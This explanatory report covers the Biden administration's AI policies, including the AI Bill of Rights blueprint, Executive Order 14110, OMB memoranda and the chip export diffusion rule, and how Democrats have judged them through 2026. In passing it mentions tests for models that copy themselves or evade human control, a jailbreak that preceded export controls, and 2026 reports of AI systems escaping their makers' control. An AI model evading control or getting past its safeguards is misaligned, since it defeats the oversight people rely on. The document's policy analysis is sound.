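# The Biden administration's AI record and how Democrats have judged it since 2024

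## How Biden's AI policy began, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Between October 2022 and January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration made federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) largely without new laws from Congress. It published principles for fair automated decisions, required reports from the developers of the most powerful models, and tried to ration advanced computer chips worldwide. Donald Trump's second administration has revoked or replaced most of these policies, and Democrats disagree about how much to bring back.

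The main steps were:

- October 2022: the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and public attention to AI rose sharply.
- July 2023: leading AI companies made voluntary commitments on safety to the White House, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Eight more companies joined in September.
- October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered most of the government's dealings with AI and imposed reporting duties on developers of the most powerful models.
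- March 2024: the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which set binding rules for federal agencies' own use of AI.
- January 2025: the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule on chip exports, Biden used his farewell address to warn of the power of technology companies, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office.

Congress passed no general AI law in these years. Its two narrow ones, the AI in Government Act (2020) and the Advancing American AI Act (2022), dealt with the government's own use of AI. Biden therefore relied on powers a president already has, such as instructing agencies, using existing trade and defence statutes, and asking companies for promises. Such measures are quick to make and to undo. For example, a later president can immediately revoke an executive order, which is a president's written instruction to federal agencies.

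Several groups of Democrats have since judged the record. Progressives, the party's left wing, want to limit the power of large technology companies. New Democrats, the business-friendly centrists, overlap with advocates of "abundance", who want to remove rules and procedures that stop government and industry from building. Other Democrats worry most about disasters that very capable AI might cause. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, for example, has published a framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Former Biden officials are also judging their own work.

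### Five principles and no legal force

The ideas in the Blueprint predate the Biden administration. In 2014 a coalition of civil rights groups published principles for big data, and President Obama's science office warned that data analysis could eclipse long-standing protections in housing, credit and employment. In 2016 ProPublica reported racial bias in the errors of a tool that predicted which defendants would reoffend. By 2019 researchers had compared 84 sets of AI principles and found that more than half shared the same five themes, including fairness, transparency and privacy. Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace this history in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint at the White House, so this is partly an insider's account, though they support it by comparing the official texts.

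In 2021 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy promised "a bill of rights for an AI-powered world". After a year of public consultation, it published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The blueprint's five principles are easiest to see through an example. Suppose a landlord buys software that scores rental applicants from credit files, court records and past addresses, and rejects everyone below a cut-off.

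1. Safe and effective systems: the vendor tests the software before use, in conditions close to the real ones, and compares its results with those of the staff who now do the job. If it performs badly, the landlord may have to do without it.
2. Algorithmic discrimination protections: the vendor uses data that represent the people who apply, and checks whether a harmless-looking input, such as an old postcode, is standing in for race.
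3. Data privacy: the software collects only what the decision needs, and applicants have some say over what happens to their data.
4. Notice and explanation: applicants learn that software scored them, and why the score came out as it did.
5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: an applicant whose file contains a stranger's eviction can reach a person able to put it right, and can sometimes opt out of automated scoring altogether.

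The landlord had no legal obligation to follow the Blueprint. A rejected applicant could not sue under it, and no agency could fine a landlord for ignoring it. The science office advises the president and does not regulate companies. The Blueprint states that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", a line that the CHRO Association's *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022) highlighted for readers in corporate personnel departments.

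Any protection the applicant had came from older law. Federal enforcement agencies said in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing rules against discrimination and unfair dealing already covered automated systems. But people have to suspect discrimination before they can complain of it, and the same agencies described many of these systems as "black boxes" that even their developers may not fully understand. The Blueprint's principles on testing and notice addressed this difficulty, and they were the parts of the Blueprint that existing law provided least reliably.

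### How the principles became rules for federal agencies

In 2023 the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and 16 Democrats in Congress led by Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts urged Biden to turn the Blueprint's principles into binding federal policy. Executive Order 14110 did this only for the federal government's own use of AI. In it Biden directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and he named the Blueprint as a source for them. OMB published a 26-page draft two days later and the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), on 28 March 2024.

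Under M-24-10, agencies first classified their AI systems. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect things like human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. OMB listed uses it presumed to fall into each category. Both categories covered simple statistical formulas as well as neural networks.

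Before using any such system, the agency had to write an impact assessment. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government’s Use of AI*, the assessment covered the system's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data. The agency also had to test the system in realistic conditions and monitor it afterwards. Where rights were at stake, it had to look for discrimination and reduce it, notify people harmed by a decision, and give them access to a human reviewer. If it had not done all this by 1 December 2024, it had to stop using the system unless it had obtained an extension or its chief AI officer had granted a waiver. The rules did not cover a private landlord's software, or a public housing authority's own software unless a federal agency was using it.

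The duty to stop made M-24-10 stronger than other federal guidance. Biden's order also pointed OMB to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, but that framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. Friedler and Selbst observe that an organisation with a high tolerance can follow it and do very little.

OMB left enforcement largely to the agencies, which assessed themselves. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 229 uses of AI, 145 of them affecting rights or safety, and obtained extensions for almost all of those 145. The evaluations it did complete, such as one of a model that predicts suicide risk among veterans, were thorough. The Justice Department reported 240 uses, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. But it entered "None" under key risks for every system in use that it had to assess, including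 biometric systems and ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems. ACLU counsel Cody Venzke had called the memorandum "an important step, but only a step" because national security agencies and state governments remained largely unchecked. The Justice Department's entries suggest that oversight was also weak within the agencies the memorandum covered.

### What survived under Trump

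On 3 April 2025 OMB, now under Trump, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. Measured against the Blueprint's principles, the two memoranda compare like this:

| Principle | M-24-10 (Biden, 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Impact assessment, testing before use, monitoring | Kept, with less detail |
| Discrimination protections | Reduce unlawful discrimination and other "harmful bias" | Look for effects that may break civil rights law |
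| Data privacy | Left mostly to existing privacy law | Look for effects that may break privacy law |
| Notice and explanation | Notify people whom a decision has harmed | Duty to notify removed |
| Human alternatives | Opt-out and human review | Opt-out removed, appeals kept |

Agencies still have chief AI officers and publish lists of their AI uses. OMB still requires them to stop using any system in the new single category, "high-impact", if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. But the White House recast the chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" in a fact sheet reported by MeriTalk, and OMB dropped election systems and many educational uses from the list of those it presumes to be high-impact.

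The cuts to the provisions on discrimination are harder to interpret. OMB shortened the whole text from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and some of the missing passages were repetitive. But Friedler and Selbst think a deliberate weakening is more likely, because the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear at all. They also cite a separate order in which Trump declared that liability for disparate impact violates the Constitution. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it, and it is the usual way algorithms discriminate. A duty to look only for illegal discrimination covers much less if the government no longer treats the most common form as illegal.

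Much of Biden's guidance on federal AI outlasted Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Friedler and Selbst stress that any large government needs such instructions, and they note that some officials served under both presidents. Congress had also required OMB to issue guidance on federal AI, and Biden never rescinded a 2020 Trump order that set principles for it. A new president could therefore rewrite the guidance but could not simply drop it. This is a strong argument for legislation for Democrats who want the Blueprint's protections to outlast an election.

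### The AI Civil Rights Act

Markey's proposal, the AI Civil Rights Act, is a statute that would apply to private companies. He and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, who chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, reintroduced it on 2 December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) would considerably change the legal position of the landlord and the software vendor.

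Before the software is used, the seller and the landlord would both have to consider whether it could plausibly cause harm. If so, each would have to hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the product, send the results to the Federal Trade Commission and publish a summary. The landlord would repeat the check every year. Neither could sell or use software with an unjustified disparate impact. To justify a disparate impact, a company would have to show that its practice was necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest, and the justification would fail if a less discriminatory method could serve that interest. Applicants would get a notice of no more than 500 words. The commission would have two years to write rules on when applicants could demand a human decision or appeal to a human. The sponsors asked only for a study of whether individual explanations are feasible.

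State attorneys general could seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of a company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater. Individuals could sue for triple damages or $15,000 per violation, and companies could not force them into arbitration.

Civil rights organisations and unions back the bill, according to *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office. So does Alondra Nelson, the former acting head of Biden's science office, who presented the Blueprint to the public in 2022. Her support and the close overlap in content suggest that the bill is the Blueprint with penalties added. This is an inference, because the sponsors spoke about biased algorithms and not about Biden's record when they announced the bill.

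The bill is still in committee in both chambers. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) lists five Senate sponsors, all Democrats, and no action since the bill was referred to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it acts first. Saxena (2026) reported in *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act, Sen. Markey Now Has a 6-Part* that Markey included protection from AI bias in the wider agenda he released in July 2026 and was still pressing Congress to adopt that agenda on 1 December.

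Whitford (2025), in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch*, noted that the sponsors intend the bill as a minimum standard that states can build on. With Congress stalled, such rules have had a chance to pass only in the states, where resistance has come from Democrats as well.

### Colorado's law and Governor Polis

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive law on "high-risk" AI, systems that help decide matters such as jobs and housing. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, companies using these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. These duties resemble those in M-24-10 but would have applied to private businesses.

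Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law but expressed "reservations". He spent two years urging legislators to revise it, and in 2025 called a special session partly for that purpose. Critics said the law was too broad, burdened Colorado businesses and left it unclear how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026). Legislators first postponed the law from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. The new bill's four sponsors were the legislature's Democratic leaders, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described broad support from both parties.

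The replacement drops the duty of care and the compulsory risk programmes. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC, a privacy group that regretted the change, lists these among the "many important safety and testing requirements" lost. The remaining requirements are mostly for notice, record-keeping and human review. CFO Dive reports that an employer whose software materially influences a rejection must describe the software's role within 30 days. Developers and users of the software also cannot shift liability for discrimination onto each other by contract.

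M-25-21, from Trump's budget office, still requires agencies to test internally but no longer requires them to notify the people affected. Colorado made roughly the opposite change and will still require companies to notify people, but no longer to test. Notice alone is cheaper for business, and it helps an applicant who has been confused with somebody else. It is much weaker against disparate impact, because an explanation given to one person cannot show how the software treats everyone else. That requires testing across groups, which is why Markey's bill relies heavily on audits.

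Polis was judging a state law, so his objections apply to Biden's Blueprint only by inference. They do show that a Democratic governor and Democratic legislative leaders found preventive duties too heavy once they applied to private companies. GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts, Markey's own state, as "consistently bullish" on AI's economic promise, though that doesn't necessarily mean she opposes civil rights rules.

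As of early December 2026, neither Colorado law is in effect. The new one takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by the same date. The 2024 law never applied to any decision, so the argument about its burden has relied entirely on forecasts.

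## Executive Order 14110 and the rules for the most powerful models

Biden imposed far fewer binding duties on private companies than Colorado's legislators, who tried to regulate every business that used AI for important decisions. His main ones applied only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. He imposed them through Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The reporting rules for these developers take up less than one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

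### From promises to compulsory reports

In the voluntary commitments of July 2023, the first seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to let outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft and share information about risks. But the government had no right to see the test results.

Biden made part of this compulsory by using the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to require developers to report:

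- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and how they guarded them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including whether a model made biological weapons easier to build, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

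Biden set no safety standard that models had to meet and gave the Commerce Department no power to delay or forbid a release. A company that found its model dangerous had to tell the government but could still release it.

The order defined the models it covered partly by their abilities, such as helping non-experts make weapons or evading human control. But a developer cannot be sure of a model's abilities before training it. Biden therefore used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for its power. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to:

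- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster of computers in one data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

A developer can estimate training compute in advance by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) and by the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training text. The 6 arises because the computer does about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with one trillion parameters, the calculation is:

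6 × 10^12 × tokens = 10^26, so tokens ≈ 1.67 × 10^13

The model crosses the reporting threshold after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens. A model half its size could train on twice as much text before its developer had to report it.

A cluster that just met the order's threshold for clusters would need 11.6 days to reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, and about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The general threshold was about five times higher, so Biden was aiming at the next generation of models.

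### What agencies finished and what they did not

In October 2024 the White House said that agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year on time, more than 100 in all, and had hired over 250 AI specialists. The administration was counting its own work, and many of the actions were reports or guidelines. But in early 2024 Commerce did begin using the Defense Production Act to collect information from developers.

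The department also set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to test models. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested models from both companies. The agreements were voluntary, so the institute's access depended on the companies' cooperation even while the order was in force.

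Commerce never finished the regulation it proposed in September 2024, which would have required quarterly reports and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It also never finalized a related rule that would have made American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. The delay mattered because Trump could cancel the executive order with a signature, while an administration normally has to give notice and invite comments before it repeals a final regulation.

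### Early objections

The US Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups such as NetChoice criticised the order within days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz had already described a draft as "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". Some critics thought it improper to use a wartime production law to supervise software in peacetime. In the administration's defence, almost every company fell below the thresholds, and those above them had to hand over information but could continue their work.

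Training compute was harder to defend as a measure because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of dangerous models. Biden anticipated this and told the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly, but it never put new ones into force.

On the left, civil rights groups welcomed the sections on discrimination and asked Congress to go further. The ACLU was concerned about how the order treated policing and national security. Biden had not required licences for powerful models, banned any high-risk uses or made companies disclose their training data. His defenders could reply that a president needs Congress for most of these measures. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, praised the order as a "comprehensive strategy for responsible innovation" but said at the time that Congress still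 had to legislate.

### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the federal code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Days later, he issued another order telling officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The mandatory reports ended, but the guidance on the government's own use of AI remained in altered form.

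The AI Safety Institute also survived. Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is weak for the size of its task. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The Trump administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

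Its independence is in doubt too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two of Trump's advisers. Some observers told the Associated Press that the move could bring the center more prominence and money, while others feared that the White House would alter or suppress its findings.

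### Trump's own controls on frontier models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a new level of hacking skill, and the Trump administration's attitude to testing changed. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Fortune (2026) that the renewed push for evaluations was a "180". Trump's officials justified the push by citing immediate threats to national security, and put less weight on ethics and existential danger than Biden's had.

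Trump nearly signed an order on voluntary testing in May, then postponed it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised him on AI, had warned that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory, according to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026). Trump signed the order on 2 June, and it expressly ruled out a compulsory licensing system.

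Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from public use. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile". OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider release.

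In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner describes the two main sets of rules in Biden's 2023 order, for AI developers and cloud companies, as "small in comparison" with Trump's programme. The center is hostile to Trump, but Insurance Journal's news report *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) also concluded that the administration was creating the licensing regime it had disclaimed.

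Even so, Biden's order would not have been sufficient. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) points out that the controls on Anthropic followed a warning from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and that Biden's order required companies to share results on this kind of weakness. If the order had still been in force in 2026, officials would have had a right to such results but no procedure for deciding what to do next. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

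Some of the industry seemed to reach a similar view. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a late June Politico report that executives at frontier AI companies considered Trump's ad hoc controls more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The business news site PYMNTS, also covering Politico's reporting, quotes Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association objecting to "an ad hoc process and a one-off license process". The association had criticised Biden's order in 2023. One adviser to the large AI companies said the companies were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it imposed controls on them as well.

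This is good evidence that companies disliked unpredictable orders, but weaker evidence that they had come to like Biden's rules. The executives spoke while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, and they were comparing a real disruption with proposals that had mostly never taken effect. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, similar to Biden's 2023 commitments. By October, start-up founders and investors were cheering his hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). They had much less to fear from controls on frontier models than the executives who complained in June did.

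### The dispute over a law to replace the order

Most Democrats working on frontier-model policy now want a statute, but they disagree about what to give up for one. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts was willing to give up some state laws. On 4 June 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have required developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, protected whistleblowers, and provided for independent verification organisations. In return, it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, an override of state law by federal law known as preemption.

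Judging from the two texts, the draft provided for more outside checking than Biden's order and, if enacted as a statute, would be more permanent. Trahan defended it as a way to meet urgent threats "without smothering American innovation". It was also a realistic offer to the Republicans who then controlled Congress, since House Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption.

The House Democrats' own Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the same day, saying in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had set up the commission to develop AI policy, and its leaders include Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. The trade union federation AFL-CIO, the ACLU and the safety group Americans for Responsible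 Innovation opposed the preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

The case against the trade is that states have passed the only broad laws on frontier models, so a three-year block would have replaced working rules with a federal system that did not yet exist. When the commission began, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, argued in a statement published by Representative Zoe Lofgren that Congress should learn from the states and avoid "blanket moratoriums". The commission's leaders are open to working with Republicans. PYMNTS (2026) reported that Lieu has his own package of AI bills with Obernolte. Gottheimer has proposed a mandatory review of powerful models.

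Trahan and Obernolte tried again on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with two more Democrats and two more Republicans, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. The sponsors still promised uniform national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the safety group that had opposed the draft, thought the bill was better but still needed "critical changes", as it wrote in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

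Trahan has since moved further from Biden's approach. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan 2026), she announced an update under which independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, and developers would report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order specific corrections or pause a model if its developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. Biden's order had given officials no such power. She also welcomed the failure of Republican attempts to block state AI laws, because those attempts would have eliminated the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Her own June draft, however, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

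The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in September 2026. The bill would outlaw both AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the precursor traits would cover systems already in use.

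The bill's sponsors plainly think that reporting is not enough, though the bill contains no verdict on Biden's order. A ban is meant for dangers that would leave officials no time to act on a report. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Trahan cites the same danger as a reason to update her bill, but she would handle it through supervision.

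### After the midterms

In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026). Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026 (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*), so they will be able to schedule the votes themselves when they take control in January.

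The result weakens the case for Trahan's original trade, because Democrats no longer need Republican leaders to bring a bill to a vote. They still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), gave any such bill "steep odds" while he is president. It also quoted Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks a law is much more likely than people expect. He suggested that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass each year, and that a crisis could overcome Trump's opposition.

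The party has not yet agreed on a bill to attach. Lieu said in June that the House commission would have a framework ready for Jeffries by the end of the year. The commission does not appear to have published one by early December, although the framework may not have been meant for publication.

Democrats are also trying to recover some of the information that companies once had to report under Biden's order. In October Lofgren and other senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to ask about their security practices and any cases in which AI tools had acted against their designers' intentions. The companies could decline to answer, but from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena them.

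## The AI diffusion rule and the limits on chip exports

Biden used export controls to influence who could develop powerful AI models, whose developers he had already asked for information under his 2023 order. The controls limited sales of the chips needed to build the models. They relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress had already given the Commerce Department broad authority over exports.

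### From China to the rest of the world

The policy grew out of the idea that AI models improve with more computing power. In 2020, researchers who later founded Anthropic published "scaling laws" showing that this improvement is predictable. Ben Buchanan, later Biden's special adviser on AI, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide the competition with China. They spent much of the next two years getting chip controls through the government.

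In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of tools for making them. The chip controls also applied to factories abroad, because the US claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. For example, a Taiwanese factory using American tools needed a US licence to ship these chips to China.

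Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the US should keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. A month later he described the policy in more modest terms, as a "small yard, high fence". He told The Wire China that the yard was small because it held only a few technologies with serious military uses, and the fence was high because the US would not sell those to China at all. China could still buy chips for uses such as gaming and consumer electronics.

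Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions for China that stayed just under the 2022 limits. In October 2023 the department changed its technical criteria to cover those chips. It also began requiring licences for sales to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because buyers there might pass chips on to China. Smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

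The national security memorandum on AI that Biden signed in October 2024 pressed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt leading commercial models. Buchanan, who worked on it, feared that the US would build the best AI but be slow to use it, much as Britain and France invented the tank but Germany used it better early in the Second World War. He says the memorandum gave officials "a lot of top cover and direction", but he and his colleagues left office three months later.

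The AI diffusion rule was meant to settle how to sell American AI abroad without losing control of it, which neither policy had done.

### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the rule a week before Biden left office. BIS justified it on the grounds that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, according to the Federal Register text copied in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

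BIS first required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country in the world. It then relaxed the requirement according to the country, the size of the order and the buyer's security. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) created what amounted to three tiers:

| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the UK | No licence and no cap for local companies | No licence for local companies, with security conditions |
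| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Licences normally available up to a national cap | Normally unavailable to local companies |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Normally unavailable | Normally unavailable |

The restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated. A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia faced the same presumption of denial as one in China, and an Indian company's subsidiary in Germany still needed a licence.

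The cap for each tier 2 country was 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. Once a country reached it, BIS would refuse further licences. A chip's total processing performance is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. The cap in chips was therefore:

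790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same figure for the cap, 50,000 advanced chips per country. A chip twice as fast would have used up twice as much of the cap. Governments that aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy could have doubled their cap.

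Fifty thousand H100s running together at 40 percent of full speed could train a model using 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, in about two months. But the cap covered all of a country's ordinary licensed buyers over three years, while the largest American companies were planning far bigger clusters of their own.

Each buyer outside tier 3 could import up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these imports did not count towards its country's cap. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were below this limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

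Companies that wanted to build large data centres abroad could apply to become "validated end users". A company from tier 1 needed only one approval to build in tier 2 countries, but it could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power in tier 2 as a whole and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the US. An American company that owned a million H100s could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in India. Companies from tier 2 could apply one country at a time, and the limit per company was set to rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Chips sold to validated companies did not count against the national caps, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

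The conditions required companies to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment, vet everyone with unescorted access, and account to BIS for their chips twice a year. BIS also banned windows in the core server areas.

The rule also controlled exports of model weights. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, so a limit on chips achieves less if the weights can go anywhere. BIS applied the control to closed models, whose developers do not publish their weights, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Developers remained free to publish weights. BIS also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than was needed to match the best published model, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved.

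### Arguments for and against

The argument for a worldwide rule started with smuggling. If the US requires licences only for countries where smugglers are known to operate, the smugglers can move to another country. Carnegie's analysts, who wanted a simpler and stronger version of the rule, compared the country-by-country approach to "whack-a-mole".

But companies could have evaded the rule by hiding who owned them. Although BIS counted subsidiaries together with their parent company, 30 shell companies that concealed their common owner could have imported about 50,000 H100s in a single year without a licence. Carnegie proposed cutting the exemption from 1,700 chips to about 300. It was also unclear whether BIS could enforce the rule worldwide. Buchanan says the best argument against the administration's chip policies was that the government couldn't enforce them, though he never heard opponents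 make it. He rejects the argument and thinks the government should build up its capacity.

Biden's officials also wanted the largest data centres to stay in the US and a few allied countries, where hostile governments would find it harder to steal models or seize hardware. Carnegie supported this aim but thought the 7 percent limit did little to achieve it, because the 25 percent limit and the security standards already applied. The 7 percent limit mainly restricted companies' choice of tier 2 countries.

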